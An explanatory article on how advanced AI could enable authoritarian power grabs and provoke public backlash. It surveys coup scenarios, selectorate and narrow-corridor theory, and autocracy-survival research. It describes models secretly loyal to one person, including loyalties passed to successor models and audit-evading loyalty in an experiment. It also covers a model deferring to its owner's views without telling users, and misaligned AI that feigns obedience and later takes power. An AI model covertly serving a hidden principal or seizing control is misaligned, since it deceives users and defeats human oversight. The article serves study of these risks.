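# Authoritarian misuse and public backlash as risks of the transition to advanced AI

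## What are the two risks, and why are they considered together?

Authoritarian misuse and backlash instability are two political risks that some writers associate with the arrival of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most work, including governing, policing and fighting. Authoritarian misuse is the use of AI by a government, company or faction to take or keep power without accountability to the people it rules. Backlash instability is political violence, a breakdown of public order, abrupt policy reversals or the failure of institutions, caused by public opposition to AI or to the people who build it. Both could arise during the AI transition, the period in which advanced AI arrives and economies and governments reorganise around it.

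The Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's north-west, is an example of authoritarian misuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei says AI-based surveillance is already used there for repression (the use of surveillance, arrest, censorship or force to prevent or punish opposition). He spends half a sentence on the case and cites no source, so it illustrates the definition but does not show how much AI added to what police and cameras could do without it.

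Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), illustrates backlash instability with a hypothetical country that swings between rapid deployment of AI, for growth and national security, and restrictions that popular anger forces on it. In his worst case, the restrictions keep AI out of healthcare and self-driving cars, where it might do a great deal of good, while work on autonomous lethal weapons speeds up.

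### Who might misuse AI

An autocracy is a political system whose rulers the public cannot remove by free and fair elections. Its rulers already hold power and need only to keep it. Amodei argues that they are currently limited by their need for other people to carry out their orders, because people often refuse to go beyond a certain point of cruelty. AI would have no such limit. He puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of possible misusers because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Other undemocratic countries worry him less because most of them cannot develop leading models, though a government with large datacentres on its soil could seize them and run somebody else's models.

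An elected government, by contrast, is constrained by courts, legislatures, the press and the next election. It can erode these constraints slowly, which political scientists call democratic backsliding, or its leader can unlawfully seize extra powers while in office, which they call a self-coup. Amodei worries that AI could weaken the safeguards that keep a democracy's army and intelligence services from turning on its citizens. Those safeguards rest partly on the number of people who would have to take part, and AI tools need very few operators. For example, he says the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution, but until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe them all and piece together the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

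Barak similarly argues that AI systems in officials' jobs would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its political opponents. An AI workforce that obeys one person or office rather than the law or the institution has "singular loyalty", the term used in later sections.

The third possible misuser is an AI company, or a faction inside a company or a state. A company lacks the legitimacy of a state, and much of what it would have to do to build the tools of an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But it has the models, datacentres and expertise, and in some cases daily contact with hundreds of millions of users whose opinions it could try to shape. It also trains the systems that other people rely on, so someone inside could give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve that person's interests.

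### What counts as backlash

Backlash is organised or widespread opposition to AI or its builders, and most of it is lawful. Voters choose candidates who promise limits, workers strike, writers and artists sue over the use of their work, and residents campaign for a moratorium on new datacentres. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) treats the moratoria, strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct political responses to material harms, including strain on electricity grids, depleted water, exploited labour and invasive surveillance. The paper objects to explaining such opposition as panic. It argues that talk of AI catastrophe makes matters worse by presenting a conflict between people as a technical problem for engineers.

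Amodei is less sympathetic. He writes that a public backlash is brewing and "could be a corrective", but that much of it targets things that are not really problems, such as datacentres' water use, and proposes remedies that would not help, such as datacentre bans. Measurements could settle the factual part of this disagreement. The rest is about who gets to say which grievances are real, and Amodei is not a neutral judge of that because he heads a company that needs datacentres.

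Abrupt policy changes are a less clear case of instability. A legislature can lawfully ban a class of AI systems, and the ban is not instability merely because an AI company dislikes it. The trouble in Barak's scenario comes from policy swings in both directions, made in fear. Mass unrest means riots or disorder that the authorities cannot contain. Targeted violence means attacks on particular people or buildings, such as an executive's home or a datacentre. A handful of attackers can carry it out, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. If a government treats peaceful opponents as the attackers' accomplices, it is policing a political disagreement as a threat, which scholars of security call securitisation.

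### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and University of Chicago political scientist James Robinson use one theory to cover two problems that seem opposite, rulers with too much power and publics that nobody can govern. MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* explains that they follow John Locke in defining liberty as freedom from violence and intimidation, together with the means to make one's own choices. People need a state to have this liberty, although a state that can protect them can also oppress them. Without a state, the strong dominate the weak, or communities limit violence through restrictive customs that Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms".

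*The Narrow Corridor* uses Thomas Hobbes's name for the state to describe three kinds of state. A "despotic Leviathan" dominates society, an "absent Leviathan" is too weak to govern, and a "shackled Leviathan" is strong but has to answer to a society strong enough to resist it. The narrow corridor is the space between the first two, where the shackled Leviathan can exist. Staying inside it takes constant effort from both the state and society. The book compares this effort to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place" (quoted in Advisor Perspectives, *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?*, 2020).

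*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) later gave a formal version, which models a contest between an elite that controls the state and the rest of society. The elite builds up state capacity, such as the ability to tax and administer, while society builds up its own capacity to organise and act together. Both kinds of capacity help to provide public goods. Each also improves its side's chances of winning any one contest, and the winner sets policy. The important assumption is that capacity is harder to build below a certain threshold than above it, so a side that starts far behind has difficulty catching up.

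The model has three long-run outcomes, each illustrated with a historical case. If the elite starts out much stronger than society, the result is a despotic state (Prussia). If society starts out much stronger, the result is a weak state (Montenegro). If the two start roughly level, each keeps investing because the other does, and both end up with a great deal of capacity (Switzerland). The strongest states in the model are therefore those with strong societies, because an elite that nobody challenges has less reason to build more capacity.

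The model's most important result for AI is that the same change can have opposite effects in different countries. A gain in state power can move a weak state into the balanced region, or a balanced one into despotism. Of two countries with equally strong societies, the one whose state was already stronger is more likely to become despotic. Acemoglu and Robinson were thinking of shocks such as war, but if the model also holds for AI, whether AI favours rulers or the ruled depends on the country, and evidence from China does not carry over directly to Denmark or Somalia.

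Any real country's exact position is hard to determine. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to measure it by scoring state and society separately over time. It places the United States, the United Kingdom and India inside the corridor, with India at about 8.5 for the state and 8.0 for society. It classifies China and Iran as despotic, and Lebanon, at about 1.9 for the state and 4.8 for society, as weak. The scores illustrate the theory better than they test it. For several countries they only repeat the book's own classification, which was quite possibly in the models' training text. The account of the Democratic Republic of the Congo also has state power rising under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, although Mobutu took power in 1965.

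### The corridor and AGI

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper uses the term for systems that perform at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which is close to advanced AI as defined above. The paper argues that AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side.

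The push towards despotism begins with what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. Governments can regulate only what they can measure. Births, deaths and company accounts are legible because states spent a long time making them so, and AGI could cheaply do the same for the rest of life. At present, someone reviews camera footage after a crime is reported, whereas a model could analyse every feed continuously. Bullock and colleagues expect this to make "perfect enforcement" possible. They give the example of Tesla, which had to recall driving software in 2022 because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, a habit it had picked up from human drivers. The law forbids this, but police mostly let it go. Once software made every instance visible to the regulator, the leniency ended. If the whole of the criminal law were enforced this way, citizens would lose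 a good deal of freedom without a single new statute. Within government, replacing officials' judgement with central systems could leave decisions to very few people.

AGI could instead weaken the state if it spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among governments. People could use it to create false identities, or financial arrangements too intricate for officials to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any government agency could track. Hostile groups could manipulate elections or coordinate insurgencies. The state would still formally exist, but it would lose its legitimacy and its ability to govern.

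This reasoning is theoretical. The paper does not estimate how likely either direction is, and both could happen in the same country at once. Its "absent Leviathan" is also not quite the same as backlash instability. In the paper, the state weakens because other people acquire powerful tools, whereas in a backlash it weakens because people reject what governments and companies are doing with AI. Either can cause a government to lose control, but the remedies would differ.

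The paper comes closest to discussing backlash when it covers history. It cites research arguing that factory employment made mass mobilisation more likely and harder to suppress, which gave workers power over autocratic elites. Democratic states in the early twentieth century adapted by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining. These were concessions, meaning transfers of income, rights or political power that reduce opposition. Concessions are the main alternative to repression when the public turns angry. On this reading, lawful backlash against AI helps a society keep pace with the power of the state, and a government that suppressed it in the name of stability would push the country towards despotism.

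### Amodei and Barak

Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In his essay, he imagines that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear from it. He gives five answers: the country might have hostile aims of its own; terrorists might use it for destruction; a dictator or a company might use it to seize power; its peaceful work might leave masses of people unemployed and concentrate wealth; and the speed of change might be destabilising in ways that are hard to foresee.

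Authoritarian misuse is the third of these, and Amodei considers two objections to this concern. The first is that nuclear weapons would still deter a conqueror. He doubts this because powerful AI might find ways to locate missile submarines, and surveillance and propaganda might give a conqueror control of a country without any clear moment at which to threaten retaliation. The second is that defences will improve along with attacks. He accepts this only where the defender has comparable AI. Even then, rival powers could hold each other off and still repress their own populations, who would have no comparable defence.

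The essay has no separate heading for backlash and raises it when discussing the economy. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, and that ordinary people lose leverage if it stops needing them. He also fears that job losses and concentrated wealth will force governments to face every other AI problem amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest. In his account, the same economic shock weakens the public's hold on its rulers and gives the public more reason to be angry. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into chains of reasoning, records one speaker going further and arguing that automation leaves the median worker without economic value, people lose their stake in the system, and society moves towards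 revolution and authoritarian control. Five speakers made the milder argument that disruption will outpace institutions.

Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, groups bad outcomes into categories that include a takeover by a few people, a worldwide shift of power towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many lesser failures add up to a disaster. Swings caused by popular backlash are part of the hot mess, and he sketches a chain of events that leads from job losses to war. His best guess is that if the transition goes badly, it will be through a hot mess. He also warns that tighter control of AI and wider distribution of it protect against different dangers.

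Amodei and Barak both have commercial interests in what they recommend. Amodei wants democracies to refuse to sell advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and to supply AI to their own intelligence and defence services, which Anthropic already does. Barak wants the best models to remain widely available, which is also how OpenAI makes its money, though he says his opinions are his own. Warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to run a tyranny also implies that the product is good. But Amodei names AI companies among the possible tyrants and supports heavier taxes on extreme wealth, and Barak wants legislatures, courts and journalists to have strong AI to monitor the government. Their interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, but don't justify dismissing their arguments.

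Both essays are mostly about systems that do not exist yet. In January 2026, Amodei thought his "country of geniuses" might be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. At that time, according to the evaluation group METR, the best model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person about four hours, most of them in software. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put a newer model at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests can measure. Barak reports that an OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude, also its own model, had led in August under human supervision, and the result was 26 percent. These results in programming, mathematics and research do not show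 that an AI system could run a ministry, police a city or command an army.

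## How could AI help a few people take power?

Amodei's point that rulers depend on other people applies to taxpayers, who can hide their income or leave the country, as well as to soldiers and officials. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists based a general account of politics, called selectorate theory, on this dependence. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who leads. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep. In a democracy, the winning coalition is enough voters to win an election, while a military dictator may need only a few dozen officers and security chiefs.

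The size of the coalition affects how a leader spends money. A leader who needs only fifty supporters can make them all rich, but one who needs millions can't pay each of them privately and does better to provide things they all use, such as roads and courts. Members of a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate also know they are easy to replace, so the leader can keep them loyal for fairly little money.

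If AI did the supporters' work, the coalition would shrink and its remaining members would become even easier to replace. In the extreme case, no coalition would remain and the theory would explain little. That is probably a long way off, because machines need electricity, chips and repairs. The people who provide these, and the people who can change the machines' instructions, would become the essential supporters until AI could replace them too.

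In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could help a few people seize power. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which they say is far beyond the systems of April 2025. They name three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

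In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how AI-enabled coups relate to ordinary ones. He says that soldiers want to avoid killing one another, so they back whichever side they expect the other soldiers to back. A small faction can win if everyone thinks it has already won. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers there expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution. A faction that wins still needs the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave power back because so many people were unhappy with how it governed. He thinks that with good enough AI, such a regime might replace the people who won't cooperate.

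### Singular loyalty

Heads of state, generals and company executives could try to get an AI workforce that obeys them personally. They could do this openly because they already have the authority to give orders and ordinary reasons to want staff who follow them.

In a hypothetical scenario from Forethought, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

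The law may not prevent this. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army under the US president's sole control would violate the intention of the Constitution, but he wasn't confident that the text rules it out, because its framers had no reason to think about robots. Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law, so an army without operators would lack that check.

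Singular loyalty could enable a military coup only if AI could replace soldiers outright and the army had deployed it widely. AI need not have replaced every soldier, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Davidson suggests that 10 percent of the systems might be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

An attempt to take power with AI is most likely to fail early, because it is visible. While people still hold most of the jobs, legislators, judges, officers and journalists can ask whose orders the machines will follow. Forethought expects a good deal of such scrutiny but worries that a war, or the threat of one, would cut it short.

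### Secret loyalty

An executive at a leading AI company is best placed to create a secret loyalty in a model, although an employee, an official or a foreign government might also try. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) uses the term only for loyalties that somebody put there intentionally. A secret loyalty could be narrow, so that the model does one fixed thing in response to one signal, or broad, so that it looks for chances to help whoever it secretly serves in every conversation and chooses its own methods. A coup would require something close to a broad loyalty.

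In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor. Eventually the army uses these systems to design or operate its equipment. The plan depends on AI being able to do most AI research, because human researchers might notice the secret loyalty and report it.

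According to *AI Integrity* (2026), current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on someone's behalf, although they may soon acquire them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small open models a narrow loyalty to one politician. Testers who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalty, but checks of the training data could reveal it.

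The nearest thing to a real case of secret loyalty is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, it was found to be looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. An accident is not a secret loyalty by the definition above, but the case shows that a widely used model can favour its owner's opinions without telling its users.

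Using a secretly loyal AI model to gain control of an army would be hard. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised systems to run different equipment, rather than a future GPT-7 being put directly in charge of every drone. The loyal model would have to build hidden control into a large share of those systems. Contractors and military reviewers, who already worry about Chinese spies inside AI companies, would check the designs. Davidson told AXRP that this "might just turn out not to be doable".

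### Exclusive access

The third risk factor is a large gap between the AI that a few executives or officials can use and the AI available to everyone else. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Researchers at Forethought expect the gap to grow as training becomes more expensive and governments take more control of development. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could also matter much more than it does now. Inside the leading company, human researchers currently need access to the best models to do their jobs, but AI could replace them, leaving fewer people with access.

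Restricting access can also be responsible. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations so they could fix their own systems first. This protected the public from hackers, but it also left one company deciding who could have the model.

It's less clear what someone could do with exclusive access alone. Davidson thinks the obvious use would be to ask for advice on getting loyal systems into the government and the army, which would make it a route to singular or secret loyalty. The alternative is to build a private army. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company invents years of new technology in months and raises trillions of dollars to build factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make drones and takes over the capital.

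That scenario needs land, materials, energy and time, however capable the AI is. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1, but accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. A government would also find it hard to overlook industry on this scale, even if it didn't know what the factories were about to make.

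The evidence on AI's political skill is mixed. Davidson recalled two studies that placed AI close to the most persuasive people, one of them an experiment on Reddit that broke the forum's rules. He expects strategic planning to improve more slowly. A model can learn to code from millions of attempts because it can quickly check whether each program runs, whereas a political plan can take years to succeed or fail.

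### A self-coup in an established democracy

The scenario Davidson described to AXRP in most detail requires neither secrecy nor brilliant strategy. An elected president has loyal supporters and a record of punishing opponents. Relations with a foreign rival get worse, and the government hurries to put AI into the armed forces. The president says that military AI must obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Critics point out that he could use it to stage a coup, but he has enough political power to get his way.

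From then on, the president increasingly ignores the limits on his office. He replaces officials who object with AI systems. When people protest, he sends machines to clear the streets, a job that human soldiers might have refused. Davidson expects little shooting, because the president benefits from looking legitimate. The coup may not take place on any single day.

Much of this has happened without AI. Davidson gives Venezuela as the clearest case of an elected leadership dismantling a democracy from within, and Hungary as a more recent case of a government removing checks on its power. AI matters most towards the end of the scenario, when the president no longer needs soldiers' cooperation. Until then, he depends on the people he means to replace, because legislators have to fund the machines, contractors have to build them and officers have to accept them.

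Armies may automate too slowly for any of this to happen soon. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help with targeting, so armies have not been slow to adopt software. But the argument that they will also replace infantry rests on a prediction that competition between states will overcome military caution. Davidson accepts that a less automated force might carry out a coup, but he thinks the regular army could then take back control, unless the plotters had another source of legitimacy, such as the president's support.

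### Tax officials who would not resign

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak gives an example that doesn't involve robots. He changes Amodei's "country of geniuses" into a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter" (the IRS is the US tax agency). He points out that authoritarian states have always needed large, obedient bureaucracies. In East Germany, one percent of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. The Soviet KGB purged its own ranks to keep them loyal. With AI, whoever trains or instructs the models could have a loyal bureaucracy without informants or purges.

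Tax officials already hold financial records on nearly everyone and have the legal power to investigate them, but they lack the time to investigate everybody and are usually unwilling to choose targets for political reasons. In 1972, Richard Nixon's White House gave the IRS commissioner a list of political opponents to investigate. The commissioner took it to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and he put it away. An AI system instructed to investigate the people on such a list might do so, and nobody would be in a position to leak it.

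The perfect enforcement that Bullock and colleagues expect could also be selective. Forethought points out that cheap AI labour would let a leader use rarely enforced laws against opponents and leave friends alone. Such selective enforcement could come much sooner than an automated army. In a second interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said that today's systems could probably already do a lot of the monitoring, and that they would make existing democratic backsliding worse without giving one person complete control. Barak adds, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, that legislatures and courts have been much slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may struggle to keep up with what the executive is doing.

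### Would AI systems refuse?

Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as officials and soldiers sometimes do. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that AI systems that followed the law and reported suspicious requests might resist misuse better than human staff, because nobody could intimidate them. He thinks that if governments and companies adopted such systems everywhere, a coup could become impossible unless most of the population wanted one.

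Barak thinks that relying on a model's character to prevent concentrations of power is "doomed to fail", and he wouldn't want to give AI the independence this would require. He believes Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance were good for civil liberties, but he would not want an "AI Snowden" deciding to publish secrets, and he considers it undemocratic for companies to build one. AI systems will also often know too little to judge what they're part of. A model in a classified facility sees only what its users show it, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and talk to the neighbours. Armies also need equipment that behaves predictably, so they will press companies for models that refuse less. Barak would rather put the effort into overseeing the people who give the orders.

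His argument works better against AI that leaks or intervenes than against AI that only refuses. A soldier can refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd without knowing whether the order is part of a larger plot, and so could an AI-controlled drone. Deciding whether to refuse to help with a tax investigation is harder, because each investigation may look lawful. The Forethought paper, which argues that AI should follow the law, admits that it's unclear what a system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what the law is.

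A refusal also fails to protect the public if the government can turn to another company. According to The New York Times' *The AI laden future we feared is already here*, Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon barred using its model Claude for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, but over the following months the Pentagon decided it could not accept these limits. At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company rejected new contract language. Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off* reports that OpenAI announced an agreement within hours. Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that it was too soon to declare victory and that the safeguards would matter more than the contract's wording.

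This dispute was about a contract, and no model refused anything, but it shows one way AI differs from an army of people. A president who dislikes a supplier's limits can look for another supplier the same day, but he can't replace a million soldiers that quickly. People disagree about who should set such limits. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called it "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law, though he said the lack of clear rules breeds distrust.

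### Rival companies and misaligned AI

Competition between AI developers would make some coups harder. Davidson argues that if ten companies have similar models, people at many of them would have to conspire, which is much less likely than one ambitious executive acting alone. The companies could also check each other's systems. But competition protects a country mainly against coups by AI companies. A head of state who wants obedient systems needs only one willing supplier, and competing suppliers may find it hard to refuse.

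Another objection is that the AI might not obey its user. AI researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. Davidson told AXRP that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army. But if the AI seemed obedient, he might stage his coup and later lose power to the machines. Misalignment therefore prevents a coup only if the plotter knows about it or fears it. Davidson accepts the uncomfortable implication that if everyone knew safety researchers had solved the problem, a would-be dictator would have one less reason to hold back.

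### Davidson's estimates

Davidson told AXRP that the United States has about a 10 percent chance of suffering an AI-enabled coup, with no end date, and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that somebody powerful would have to attempt something outrageous and that the attempt would have to work. He gave each step a probability of about 40 percent, which multiplies to 16 percent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company executive or a head of state could try it.

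In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he put the risk for the United States at about 10 percent over the next 30 years. He thought it would be around 2 percent if existing political trends continued and AI played no part. The difference shows how much of his concern comes from expecting very rapid progress in AI. He gave no figure for the next five years but would not rule out a coup in that time, because AI might soon automate its own research. He is more worried about China and Russia, where he thinks the rulers are already at least halfway through the process.

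### Losing influence without a coup

People might lose their influence over governments even if nobody tries to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep institutions working in their interests in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because economies and states can't function without their work. The second way is easy to underestimate because no society has ever been without it.

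In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, people earn less and have less to spend. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little financial reason to care whether its citizens are represented.

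This result could come about without anyone wanting it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that leave decisions to AI to outcompete companies that insist on human supervision. They also expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take, which makes it more likely that AI takes them. The companies that gain will use their money to influence politics and public opinion. In the milder version of this future, people are richer than today but have little say over what the economy is for. In the harsher version, people struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

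*Gradual Disempowerment* is only partly about a few people taking power, because it argues that much of the power could pass from humans to AI systems. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) focuses more on the people who own or control the AI. It argues that states and companies invest in ordinary people because those people produce things and pay taxes, and that once AI gives a better return, the powerful will have less reason to pay for schools or share what they earn.

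Barak doubts that any of this could last in a working democracy. If AI hurts most voters, he argues, they will make the government do something about it, especially since few people in either US party believe in completely free markets and people in both dislike AI. Pensioners are evidence for his view. Most no longer work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote in a state that still depends on other people's work, and that nobody knows what would happen to elections in a state that needed no one's work.

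### What oil states suggest

*The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the resource curse, the idea that oil and minerals make governments less accountable because rulers can fund themselves with these resources instead of taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. It can also make a country rich without moving people into the kinds of education and work that lead them to demand a say in government.

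Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing oil states with other states can mislead, because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on resources. On the whole they did not, and in many of the tests they became slightly more democratic.

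Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time span hides a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the money from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross allowed for a break around 1980, they found that oil did hold back democracy afterwards. If they are right, it matters most who receives the money. For AI, that could be the state, a few companies or a wider group of shareholders. A country that hosts no major AI company might receive very little.

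Oil is an imperfect guide to AI and could make the risk look either too small or too large. Oil rulers can do without much of their citizens' tax, but they still need soldiers, police and officials. A state that could replace those workers with AI could depend on its people much less than any oil state has. But rulers who don't need taxes don't always neglect their citizens. The Gulf monarchies give theirs generous benefits and very little power, which is closer to the milder future in *Gradual Disempowerment* than to the harsh one. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. The oil studies give some support to the fear that states will become less accountable when they need less from their citizens, but they also suggest that a country with strong institutions before the money arrives has a good chance of keeping them.

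## Could an autocracy that relies on AI last indefinitely?

An AI-enabled takeover would do the most damage if nobody could ever reverse it. Some writers use "lock-in" for a point after which an important feature of society becomes very hard to change, and "stable totalitarianism" for a government that controls nearly all of life and nobody can remove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes such a regime, like human extinction, as an existential risk, because humanity would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

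So far, countries that lose their democracy have often regained it. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes a study of 96 episodes of democratic backsliding between 1900 and 2019, nearly 70 percent of which ended in authoritarian rule. But other research found that most countries whose democracies broke down eventually returned to democracy, especially in the last 30 years. Whether AI would change this depends on what has brought autocracies down in the past.

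### How autocrats have lost power

Autocracies have ended because insiders removed the ruler, the public rose up, a succession was contested, outside powers defeated the regime or the economy failed. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 autocrats who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, which excludes deaths in office, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Uprisings removed 32 and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, together about a fifth. Assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16.

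These figures don't count economic failure separately because it usually acts through another cause. In Romania, nearly a decade of severe shortages led to riots in December 1989. Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally to condemn the riots, and the crowd turned on him. He offered higher salaries and then sent in the security forces, but as the protests spread, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest.

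A regime can also outlast many leaders. After Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. Svolik's 68 percent therefore doesn't mean that coups end two-thirds of autocracies. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found that treating every change of leader as the end of a regime understates the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent, while counting only transitions to democracy as the end of a regime overstates their survival by 100 percent, since one autocracy often replaces another.

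Coups have also become rarer. They accounted for as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s but under 10 percent in the last decade of the data, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends Svolik's data to 2012. The share of autocrats ousted by revolts tripled after the Cold War, from 4 to 12 percent. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think the fall in coups had several causes, including a change in Western foreign policy and a sharp decline in the number of military regimes.

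Any one revolt, however, has become less likely to succeed. Erica Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, examined campaigns to overthrow a government or win territorial independence, and counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Of the campaigns that had finished by 2019, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones and 26 percent of the violent ones had succeeded. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 percent in the 1990s but has been below 34 percent since 2010, and the rate for violent campaigns has dropped to 8 percent. Revolts could still bring down more rulers than before because people attempted more of them. In the 2010s, 96 nonviolent campaigns began, up from 60 in the decade before.

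In 2020, Chenoweth mostly blamed the movements for their declining success rate. The average campaign had shrunk from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent, and organisers relied too much on street protests and social media. Chenoweth has since put more emphasis on governments, pointing out in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* that armed and peaceful movements are failing more often at the same time, which suggests that governments have got better at defeating them. The decline in success was already clear by 2020, so the AI systems of the last few years didn't start it.

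### Which causes would AI remove?

AI could protect an autocrat most against removal by insiders. Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can make him share power only by threatening to replace him. But they can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed, so he can gradually take more power. If he succeeds often enough, he becomes an "established autocrat" whom his inner circle can no longer threaten. Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi all reached this position, and their rule was ended by a stroke, a foreign invasion and an uprising, respectively.

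AI could help more dictators get that far, by monitoring generals and ministers and by supplying a loyal workforce to replace them. Their allies could see this coming, though, and would have good reason to act while they still could, so the risk of a coup might rise before it fell. Somebody would also have to run the monitoring, and a security chief who decides what the dictator sees is well placed to replace him.

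Uprisings succeed largely by persuading people inside the regime to stop cooperating. In 2000, police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd, according to Harvard Magazine. Autocrats have since trained their forces to resist this impulse, purged officers whose loyalty they doubted, or brought in foreigners, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops. Replacing soldiers with armed machines would be the next step. Chenoweth suggests that movements facing loyal security forces should try to win over business leaders instead. This could work while the regime needs businesses and their workers, but perhaps not if AI ran the economy.

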